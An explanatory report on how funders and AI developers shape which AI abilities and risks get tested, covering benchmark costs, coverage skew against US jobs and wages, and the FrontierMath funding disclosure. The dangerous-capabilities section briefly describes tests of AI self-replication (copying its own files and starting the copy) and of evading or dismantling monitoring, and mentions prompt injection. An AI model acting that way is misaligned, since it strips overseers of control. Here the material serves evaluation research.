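# How funder priorities shape which AI abilities and risks get measured

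## Who pays for AI tests and how money reaches them

Much of what the public knows about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and what harm they might cause, comes from tests. The companies that build the systems run many of these tests themselves, and outside firms, government institutes, universities and charities run or pay for others. Many tests cover programming, multi-step computer tasks and a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few cover most of the world's languages, slow effects on society or everyday reliability. Because every test costs money, this pattern may reflect what funders want. Checking whether it does requires a few definitions and a rough idea of where the money goes.

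### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of old maths-competition problems with an answer key, and a system's score would be the share it gets right. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, compares benchmarks to school examinations in its primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025), and warns that they do not capture how people use a system after release or its long-term effects.

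"Evaluation" is a broader term than "benchmark" and covers any systematic test of an AI system. For example, a hospital could evaluate a chatbot without a benchmark by letting ten nurses use it for a week and having a doctor check the advice it gave them.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a text window for typing commands). If someone asks for a train ticket, an ordinary chatbot explains how to buy one, whereas an agent opens the railway's website, compares the fares and fills in the form.

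An evaluation is first-party if a developer tests its own model and third-party if someone else tests it, even if the developer hires them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, instead calls testing by hired outsiders "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for independent testers. The broader definition of "third-party" has the advantage of treating who pays as a separate question.

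When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, system cards vary substantially in how they describe third-party involvement and often omit details of method.

### From an idea to a published score

Suppose a researcher plans a test of whether an AI agent can close the monthly accounts of a small bakery. Choosing that subject costs little, perhaps a few weeks of the researcher's salary, but the salary comes from an employer or a funder with its own goals. The choice also determines most of what the finished test can reveal. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, places purpose and scope in a "design" stage before construction.

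The test then needs tasks built from material such as invoices and bank statements, perhaps with a receipt missing. A language model can write such material cheaply. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for information and write research reports, lists $1,611 in model charges for building its 144 cases, or about $11 a case. That sum excludes pay for the people who designed the procedure.

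Human experts are a much larger expense. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, used 71 specialists from eight fields to help check its material. The records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 scoring criteria, and the final benchmark kept 406 tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates the review bill for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, by multiplying 30 tasks per occupation by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the occupation's average hourly wage. The reviews would total about 12,000 hours of professional time. The estimate is rough because it uses the time people took to judge a model's answer, 109 minutes, in place of the time they took to check a task. The paper rates its confidence in the estimate as low to medium. The estimate also omits drafting and editing, so the real bill was probably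 higher.

Experts may also have to take the test, since an AI's score is more meaningful when compared with a human score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 researchers to provide this comparison and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started a task.

The test now needs a scorer. A short program can check the bakery's closing balance, which is either right or wrong. The clarity of the agent's covering note to the owner is harder to check and requires a human reader or a second AI model acting as judge. Marking can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and are marked on 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, puts the cost of one agent's attempts at all 20 papers at about $8,000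 and the cost of marking them at $1,320 with a small judge model. With a stronger judge, marking would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total. Because many groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI made a cheaper variant that does not run the agents' code.

Once the tasks and scorer are ready, testers need access to the models and the computing power, or compute, to run them. Anyone can use most released models by paying per query. Testing an unreleased model or examining a model's internal workings usually requires the developer's consent. Some researchers depend on free credits from technology companies, including companies whose models they are testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes an African-language benchmark that relied on credits from five providers, each with its own application and time limit.

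Running a test takes labour as well as compute. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, divides the work of an automated evaluation into designing a protocol, experimenting with ways to draw out a model's best performance, and writing, running and debugging code. The compute cost depends heavily on which model is tested. One full run of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in a terminal, costs an estimated $285 for the cheapest model and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest. For each model, between 83% and 99% of the money went on tasks it never solved. A single run can also give a misleading result, and repeating it multiplies the cost. The Hugging Face article estimates that a $40,000 sweep of nine models over nine benchmarks would cost roughly $320,000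 with eight runs of each.

Publishing a test result costs little compared with running the test. The result goes into a paper, a public ranking or a system card, often as a single accuracy figure without the underlying records. When the records are missing, anyone who wants to know more has to pay for the same runs again.

Benchmarks need maintenance as they age. Somebody has to test new models, correct mistakes in the answer key, and eventually retire the test. Project grants are poorly suited to this work. Adan and colleagues examined five African capability-benchmarking projects, and none documented access to compute beyond its current project, though each would need it to test later models.

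### Who the payers are

AI developers pay their own staff and outside testers to test models, and they also give away free use of their models. Commercial buyers pay for tests of the work they want a product to do. Data vendors, which sell training material to developers, sometimes sell evaluations too. Safety philanthropies, which include foundations and individual donors, fund tests because they fear severe harm from AI.

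Governments test models through their own institutes, hire contractors, award grants and publish guidance on methods. For example, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on unseen data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Academic funders, chiefly research councils and universities, pay for the salaries, students and equipment of researchers who propose their own questions. Development donors support work meant to benefit poorer countries. A Hewlett Foundation grant, for instance, paid for the processors that Sunbird AI used in its speech recognition work in Uganda.

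Several of these payers can support the same test. A professor on a government salary may use a foundation's grant to hire annotators and a developer's free credits to run the models, and each of the three funders has some influence over what the professor can do.

### Five ways to shape what gets measured

The simplest way for a funder to shape what gets measured is to choose a subject and pay someone to build a test for it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements for developing tests: a government does it alone, a government works with a contractor, an outside group does it on a grant, or an AI company does it directly. A contract or grant leaves a record, so this kind of influence is fairly easy to trace, but the record doesn't show whether someone else would have built the same test anyway.

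A payer can also influence measurement by choosing which existing tests to report, without building or cancelling any. A developer preparing a system card, for example, picks which benchmarks to include. Scores that appear at a product launch reach customers and journalists. Aspen Digital observes that popular benchmarks influence which research gets funded and published, so the choice of which scores to publicize can affect which tests people build later.

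Granting or refusing access to models and compute is a stronger means of influence, and it belongs mostly to developers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that because the leading AI companies hold the data, logs and models, they largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Developers seldom need to refuse access outright to limit testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out long or large tests. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This should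 widen access, but the companies will still be the ones granting it.

Funders can also withdraw money or let it run out. All twelve African projects in the study by Adan and colleagues ran on grants, credits or joint exercises with an end date. When such support ends, the old scores remain available, but the next generation of models goes untested. Outsiders may not notice for some time, because a published benchmark looks much the same whether or not anyone maintains it.

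The last way needs no action from the payer. People who build tests want the next grant, contract or sale, and they can guess what will win it. A doctoral student who expects coding benchmarks to lead to a job at an AI company may never propose anything else. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Investors also have a less direct influence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes capital flowing towards developers with high scores, which makes the benchmarks behind those scores more valuable to everyone who works on them. The paper presents a conceptual map and a simulation based on it, so it shows how anticipation could work but not how often it does. Direct evidence will always be hard to get, because anticipation produces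 no rejected applications or cancelled contracts and looks like free choice from the outside.

### Choosing the subject and distorting the result

Influencing what gets tested is different from influencing the results. Medical researchers have studied both for longer than AI researchers have. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, said that bias can enter a study through the question, the method, the conduct of the work or the publication of results. In one of her examples, Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Even if every exercise study were faultless, a reader who relied on them would learn almost nothing about sugar.

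Funding can distort a study's findings. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* summarises a "funding effect" across many fields, in which industry-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor, whatever the quality of their methods. AI testing creates similar incentives. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to vendors that both supply a developer with training data and evaluate its models, which gives them a reason to write tests on which that client does well. Kalkar and colleagues worry about developers who choose and pay their own evaluators, and compare them with the banks that shopped among credit-rating agencies for a top grade before the 2008 financial crisis.

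Missing tests and unreliable results can have the same cause. A three-day testing window, for example, excludes subjects that take longer to test and weakens the results on those that fit. But identifying the two problems requires different evidence. An outsider with access and money can check a suspicious result by rerunning the test and comparing the scores. Finding a missing test requires comparing the existing tests with some standard of what testing should cover.

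Funders can influence the choice of subject at nearly every step, from first idea to upkeep, so they clearly have the means to make testing uneven. But other causes could produce much the same pattern. A program can mark code in seconds, whereas a five-year study of how chatbots affect a town's schools would be slow and expensive whoever funded it. Researchers also have interests of their own, which funders sometimes follow. These other causes leave open how much of the unevenness comes from what funders want.

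## What it means for coverage to be skewed

Testing is skewed when some subjects get more tests, and others fewer, than an outside standard would give them. Suppose a school sets an exam with 60 questions on mathematics and 40 on history. Mathematics gets more than its share of questions if pupils have equal lesson time in both subjects, but the exam matches the timetable if they have three hours of mathematics for every two of history. But if each history question requires an essay while each mathematics question takes a minute, pupils spend most of the exam on history.

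The claim that AI testing is skewed has a definite meaning only once three things are chosen. The first is a collection of tests, such as all public agent benchmarks or all the scores in developers' release announcements. The second is the unit to count, which could be a benchmark, a single task within a benchmark or a published score. The third is an outside distribution to compare the tests against. Employment is a natural choice for tests of work, and the number of speakers is one for tests of language.

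The representation ratio expresses the comparison as one number:

representation ratio = a subject's share of the tests ÷ its share of the yardstick

In the school with equal lesson time, mathematics has 60% of the questions and 50% of the lesson time, so its ratio is 1.2. History's ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means proportional coverage, which isn't always desirable. For example, a hospital may sensibly check its surgeons more often than its receptionists, regardless of how many of each it employs. A ratio far from 1 needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

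How skewed coverage looks can depend on whether one counts benchmarks or scores. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, or roughly 160 results per benchmark. If testers run a coding benchmark on 500 models and a Swahili benchmark on three, each counts as one benchmark, but coding has 500 scores and Swahili has three. What counts as one benchmark is also ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues point out that one well-known leaderboard combines six separately maintained benchmarks, while a single mathematics benchmark divides into algebra, geometry and other parts that could be counted separately.

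### Agent tests and American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. To be included, a benchmark had to place the AI system in an interactive environment, such as a browser or desktop, where it acts and observes the result, and had to include some tasks that resemble real work. The labour market data came from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations in 23 families, and from official figures on employment and pay.

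Benchmark builders and labour statisticians describe work in different words, so Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each task's instructions and the list of occupations, and asked it to pick every part of the list that applied. A test in which an agent closes a bakery's monthly accounts, for example, might go under business and financial operations, then accountants, then preparing adjusting journal entries. They used the same procedure to match each task to a second list of 41 general skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

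Mapping all 72,342 tasks would have taken a lot of resources and revealed little, since many benchmarks repeat near-identical tasks. The researchers therefore drew tasks from the large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added almost no new kinds of work. They sampled 300 of the 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a test of online shopping, and 10,288 tasks overall. Shuffling the sampled tasks 500 times and reapplying the stopping rule gave similar results, so the order of the tasks probably mattered little.

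GPT-5 found a valid occupational match for 91.2% of the examples. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with about nine in ten of its choices. Disagreements often came from vague instructions, such as "Build a music recommendation system," which could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming. The choice between the two affects the measured skew, since programmers can write software for almost any industry.

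Computing and mathematics dominated the results, although Wang and colleagues put the field's share of employment at only 7.6%. They also estimated how much of each occupation's work is digital, since agents that operate computers can't do physical work. The estimates were 88% for management, 71% for architecture and engineering, and 70% for legal work. Yet management had 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. A lack of digital work therefore can't explain why these fields get so few tests.

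*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Wang and colleagues, reports 19,179 mapped examples. A newsletter article about the study counts 8,622 examples in computing and mathematics, or about 45% of that total. The field accounts for 7.6% of jobs, so its representation ratio, its share of examples divided by its share of jobs, is about 5.9.

The ratio is less exact than it looks. The newsletter gives 676 examples for management, or 3.5% of the total, but the paper's figure of 1.4% implies about 270. The newsletter also says a different model did the mapping, so its count for computing deserves some caution.

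The total of 19,179 is larger than the sample of 10,288 tasks, probably because one task can belong to several occupational families, as 77.1% of the examples did. If so, 45% is computing's share of all the matches between tasks and families. Dividing computing's 8,622 matches by the number of sampled tasks instead suggests that about 84% of the tasks involve computing in some way. That figure may better describe what agents have to do in these tests, but it doesn't work in the representation ratio, because the shares of the 23 families would add up to far more than 100% and a ratio of 1 would no longer mean proportional coverage.

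The newsletter puts computing and mathematical employment at 5.2 million jobs. If that is 7.6% of the total, the total is about 68 million, less than half the number of people who work in the United States. Wang and colleagues describe the 7.6% as a share of total employment, but they also calculate a version of employment that counts only the digital part of each job, which may explain the smaller total. Out of all American jobs, which number more than 150 million, computing's share would be about 3.4% and its ratio about 13. Computing is heavily over-represented on either basis, but how heavily depends on whether the total includes non-digital work.

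### Changing the unit, the collection or the yardstick

Software engineering's share of the collection that Wang and colleagues describe depends heavily on whether one counts benchmarks or tasks. They class eight of the 43 benchmarks (19%) as software engineering, but those eight contain 24,500 of the 72,342 tasks (34%). In the sample, which limits the weight of large benchmarks, their share is 25%. One benchmark, ColBench, accounts for 20,020 of the 24,500 tasks. Without it, software engineering would fall to under 9% of all tasks.

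All of these shares are lower than the 45% from matching tasks to occupations, because benchmarks in other classes also require computing. For example, an agent that reproduces a scientific paper may spend most of its time running code. A count based on the benchmarks' own labels would leave out this computing work.

A collection of benchmarks can also cover a wide range of work and still be lopsided. Wang and colleagues measure breadth by "coverage", the percentage of categories that at least one task reaches. The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the occupational categories and 85.4% of the skills. OpenAI's GDPval has the greatest breadth of any single benchmark in the set, with only 220 tasks. Because one task is enough to cover a category, this measure reveals complete gaps but shows little about how testing is distributed. Among the skills, testing concentrates on getting information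 and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how much each skill matters in them. Interaction with other people gets very little testing, although most jobs involve it.

The low figures for law and management cover only agent tests. Wang and colleagues left out tests that a model completes in a single step, such as classifying a document or answering a short question. They note that many fields with few agent tests already have plenty of these simpler ones. The 0.3% figure for legal work in agent tests therefore doesn't show that AI testing as a whole neglects law.

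Besides employment, Wang and colleagues measure against the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their median pay. The newsletter gives both figures for three groups of occupations, and the last two rows of the table show the example counts divided by each figure.

| | Computing and mathematics | Office and administrative support | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped examples | 8,622 | 3,186 | 676 |
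| Jobs | 5.2 million | 18.2 million | 11 million |
| Yearly wage bill | $564 billion | $870 billion | $1,326 billion |
| Examples per million jobs | 1,658 | 175 | 61 |
| Examples per $1 billion of wages | 15.3 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

Computing has about nine and a half times as many examples per job as office work, but only about four times as many per dollar of wages, because computing jobs pay much better. The gap between computing and management grows from 27 times per job to 30 times per dollar, because managers earn slightly more. With the paper's lower figure for management, both management gaps would be about two and a half times as large.

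Weighting by wages instead of jobs divides a group's representation ratio by its pay relative to the average. If computing workers earn twice the average wage, a ratio of 6 by jobs becomes 3 by wages. The ratio rises for groups paid less than the average. Wang and colleagues name personal care and service as another field with little testing, and its low pay makes that gap look smaller by wages than by jobs.

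The better yardstick depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how many workers AI agents might affect should count jobs, while an investor who wants to know where agents could save the most money would look at wages. Under both yardsticks, a programming test counts as informative only about programmers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming could also speed up work in the many other fields where software is useful, but they add that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to those fields. An agent that writes excellent code for a payroll system may still get wrong which employees are entitled to overtime.

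Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders have chosen tasks more for convenience than for employment or economic value, favouring those with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Their data show what the tests cover, but not why people built them. The counts would be the same whether people built coding tests because a funder wanted them or because researchers found them easy to mark.

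### Dangerous capabilities

Tests for severe risks look almost absent in one collection and plentiful in another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, concentrates on four such risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

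Emmerson and colleagues cite an earlier study, from August 2025, that matched existing benchmark questions to this code and found substantial gaps. It covered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks whose results large developers often disclose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which of the code's 13 capabilities and nine harmful tendencies each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand, the model's capability labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

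Only 17 of the 194,955 questions tested CBRN capabilities, 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and five tested whether a model could act autonomously. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. MMLU, a large set of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 59% of the total, and BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, another 30%. Neither was designed to test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The counts show that a reader of these familiar benchmark scores would learn next to nothing about catastrophic risks, but not whether anyone tests for those risks elsewhere.

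In the same data, the result depends on the unit counted and the labels used. Social bias accounts for 29% of questions and unreliable performance for 19%. If each benchmark counts equally regardless of its size, bias falls to 17% and unreliability rises to 31%, because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ. The labels matter even more for harmful manipulation. Questions that directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3% of the total. Adding questions on related matters, chiefly false statements and bias, raises the figure to 88%. A summary could report either figure as "coverage of manipulation".

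System cards form a very different collection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways of testing whether a model could help with CBRN harm or cyberattacks, and cites Anthropic and OpenAI system cards as examples. The first is automated testing, which can be done in large numbers. The second is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. The third is human uplift trials, which estimate how much the model helps by comparing a group that attempts a task with it to a group that attempts the task without it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that leading companies increasingly rely on external evaluations of dangerous capabilities before release.

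Leading developers and their outside testers test heavily for severe risks around a release, but in 2025 the six familiar public benchmarks did not. The share of testing that goes to severe risks also depends on the unit used to count it. An uplift trial may need months of work and dozens of participants but counts as one test, while 17 multiple-choice questions that a model can answer in under a minute count as 17. Severe risks would have a much larger share if testing were measured in money or hours instead of questions.

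Heavy testing for dangerous capabilities doesn't always produce evidence that outsiders can use. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for these tests, describes the existing ones as tied to one company, limited to one capability, or reported in ways that can't be combined into a single profile. A safety researcher comparing two companies' models could find many test results for each and still not know which model is more dangerous.

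Since August 2025, researchers have published tests in several areas that the six benchmarks did not cover, so the zeros recorded in 2025 no longer describe public testing as a whole. Emmerson and colleagues organised 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes self-replication tasks, such as finding a model's files, copying them to another machine and starting the copy. It also tests evasion of monitoring in five stages, from noticing oversight to dismantling it, and its CBRN tasks range from recognising hazards to planning a synthesis.

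Coverage is still uneven, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge about their own collection. Of the answers that needed judgment, two AI judges both marked 12,039, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. These counts are a rough guide because they leave out items that a program could mark, and because the researchers limited how many items each benchmark could contribute. A benchmark can also fill a gap in the literature without appearing in a product launch, and it is unclear whether developers now report the newer tests as routinely as they reported MMLU.

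For severe risks, the denominator of the representation ratio is hard to establish. Jobs and wages come from official statistics, but no agency publishes the share of expected harm that will come from engineered viruses or uncontrollable AI. The 2025 counts used the code's list of capabilities and tendencies as a checklist, which can be used to find subjects with no tests but not to decide how many tests a subject deserves. Suppose 5% of a collection concerns loss of control. Someone who expects half of all serious AI harm to come from that source would calculate a ratio of 0.1 and consider the subject neglected. Someone who expects 1% would calculate a ratio of 5 and consider it overrepresented. They could agree on every test in the collection and still get different ratios because they disagree about the risks.

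### Skew, scarcity and poor quality

Skew depends on each subject's share of the tests, so if every funder paid for twice as many tests of each kind, the representation ratios would stay the same. Because the shares add up to 100%, one subject can be over-represented only if another is under-represented.

Coverage is scarce when there are too few tests in absolute terms, which can happen without skew. A new field with one test for each of its ten subjects could be balanced and still have far too little testing. The difference matters in law. *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* (Finck, 2026) argues that the field has no benchmark for doctrinal legal reasoning, the work of applying statutes and precedents to a case. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems used by courts to have "appropriate accuracy", and the paper argues that this requirement can't have practical content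 without such a benchmark. Cutting the number of coding tests would raise law's share of AI tests, but a court choosing software would still lack the benchmark it needs.

Poor question quality is a separate problem, and a high question count can hide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks vary widely in quality and scope, and that their validity is often hard to judge. Among the 194,955 questions examined in 2025, more than 100,000 counted as tests of a model's tendency to make things up. Most of those came from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question could count as an invention, even if the model just didn't know. Another 9,502 counted as tests of handling images, sound and other media, but many of them only described a picture or diagram in words. Both subjects therefore had much less useful testing than their question counts suggest.

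The quality of a benchmark can also decline as models improve. When many models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, scored 14 models on nine severe risks and found average scores of 95% or more on two of them. The paper presents this as evidence that current safety training deals with those risks effectively. It could equally mean that the tests are too easy, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a count of benchmarks would still show both risks as covered.

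Realism matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to an occupation from how well it represents that occupation. Filling in one field of an invoice is relevant to accountancy, but accountants also deal with missing receipts, impatient clients and recent rule changes. If every agent test of accountancy used simple forms, accountancy could have a ratio of exactly 1 and employers would still learn very little about whether to trust an agent with their books.

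These distinctions affect what counts as evidence about funders. A general shortage of money would make tests scarce in every subject, and careless construction would lower their quality. Neither would by itself explain why computing accounts for nearly half of the occupational matches in agent benchmarks and law for 0.3%.

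## What AI developers build, fund and publicise

AI developers influence testing by writing tests, paying outsiders to write them, and choosing which scores to announce. A company that wants to show off a new model's mathematical ability could have its staff write problems, hire university mathematicians to write them, or, for far less money, quote the model's score on last year's olympiad.

### Which scores developers announce

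*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four Chinese companies. The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Twenty-seven of the releases mentioned no benchmarks.

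The researchers sorted the benchmarks by what each benchmark's creators say it measures, because AI developers label them too inconsistently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cite it present it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The table shows some of the larger and smaller categories. Baack and colleagues give yearly counts with percentages, and dividing a count by its percentage gives the total. One benchmark can belong to several categories.

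| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks announced in 2025 | Of these, new in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 | 8 |
| Understanding images, audio and video | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning and general knowledge | 45 | 9 |
| Coding | 25 | 7 |
| Use of tools by agents | 13 | 7 |
| Planning and carrying out many steps | 12 | 12 |
| Performance across languages | 8 | 3 |
| Translation | 5 | 0 |

Mathematics has twice as many benchmarks as coding and also leads in popularity. To stop developers with many releases from dominating the ranking, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that used each benchmark by the number of releases that mentioned it, then took the square root. A benchmark mentioned in 16 releases scores 4 if they all come from one developer and 8 if they come from four. The most popular was AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, followed by GPQA Diamond,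 a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench. Baack and colleagues class ten of the top 15 as testing mathematics, including GPQA Diamond, though their own breakdown shows that it contains only chemistry, physics and biology. Three of the 15 test coding and one tests performance across languages.

Convenience explains the popularity of school competition mathematics as a test of AI models better than direct demand does, since few customers need a model that wins such competitions. Somebody else writes the AIME every year, and a program can mark it instantly because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Baack and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and coding in general, where testers can draw on existing competitions and established procedures.

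The creators of some popular benchmarks present them as measures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Baack and colleagues argue that developers who highlight these scores are implying that their models could replace human workers, and they suspect a marketing motive. They may be right, but their argument rests on published texts, which are weak evidence of why a company chose one benchmark over another.

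Even the benchmarks of "general" knowledge lean towards science. In the five that Baack and colleagues examined closely, 30.4% of questions concern science, 7.3% law and 3.1% art and design. Mathematics alone accounts for about 10% of the questions, more than law.

The number of agent tests grew quickly during 2025. All 12 planning benchmarks were new that year, as were seven of the 13 on tool use, and announcements mentioned such tests more often as the year went on. Mentions of mathematics, coding and general reasoning benchmarks fell. The drop in mentions of coding benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that developers tested less programming, since Wang and colleagues found that many agent tests require it.

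### Selective reporting

Of the 231 benchmarks in the dataset, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in a single release. Some of this lack of overlap is to be expected, because an image generator needs different tests from a programming assistant, and a benchmark released in November had little time to be adopted by December.

A developer could also leave out the tests on which its model did badly. If two models are equally good and their scores on 20 benchmarks differ only by luck, each model will win about ten. Each company can then publish only the benchmarks its model won, and a reader who sees only one company's list will think that model is clearly better.

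Baack and colleagues think announcements probably don't cover everything developers test internally. But their dataset contains only the benchmarks developers chose to mention, so no one can tell from it how often companies dropped bad results. Finding out would require a list of the tests each company ran, ideally one the company had committed to before seeing the scores.

Developers seem to keep citing benchmarks that have known errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after that review.

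The researchers claim that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias or safety. For example, none tests resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. The researchers' claim is slightly too strong, because two health benchmarks in the dataset are in a category they define as covering accuracy and safety.

A much bigger limitation is that Baack and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers report most of their safety tests. They left them out because they wanted to study how companies advertise models to the public. The dataset, though good evidence about advertising, is therefore poor evidence of how much safety testing took place.

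The findings cover only one year, so they can't show a long-term trend. One researcher assigned the categories, and the other two reviewed them without independently repeating the work.

### Who writes the tests

Companies employ more of the people who write these benchmarks than universities do. In the dataset, 43.9% of authors were affiliated with industry, 39.0% with academia, 10.1% with non-profits and 0.4% with government. For benchmarks new in 2025, industry's share was 49.3% and academia's was 33.0%. Among the new benchmarks that Western developers used, industry's share was 64.5%.

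These percentages are shares of authors, not of benchmarks. The dataset has roughly 2,400 authors, so a project such as Humanity's Last Exam, which lists hundreds, can count as much as dozens of ordinary papers. "Industry" also includes companies that don't develop the models being scored. An author's employer may not have funded the benchmark, so one written by a non-profit with a developer's money would count as non-profit work.

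AI developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone created ten. Nineteen of the 36 were new in 2025, making up 29% of the dataset's roughly 65 benchmarks from that year. The share among older benchmarks was 10%.

Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that developers increasingly write their own tests. It could also be a result of looking at a single year. If companies promote their own benchmarks at one launch and drop them by the next, self-made tests will look recent in whatever year someone counts them. The paper also misdates at least one benchmark, putting the coding test SWE-bench Verified in 2025, although OpenAI released it in August 2024. Correcting this changes the percentages only slightly.

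A developer that writes a test chooses the subject, difficulty and marking, and each choice can favour its own model, even without cheating. A company that has spent a year training a model to use spreadsheets will naturally think of spreadsheet tasks when it writes a test of office work. If the company publishes the test, rivals can run it too, but their results will also reflect the company's idea of what office work involves.

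### FrontierMath, a commissioned test

AI developers can fund benchmarks that other organisations build. OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot.

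OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and owns all of them. It has the solutions to 250. For the other 50, known as the holdout set, it was to receive the questions but not the answers. Epoch can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the problems alongside their solutions, while its competitors could not.

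The public learned about this in stages. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission, which Epoch had requested but not yet received. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it unveiled its o3 model in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or had access to them. It explained those terms only after a contractor complained on the web forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reported the complaint in January.

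Most of those mathematicians had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the complaint summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had limited what Epoch could say. But Epoch later conceded in a clarification that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from disclosing that a developer was paying. In that case, Epoch was responsible for much of what contributors weren't told.

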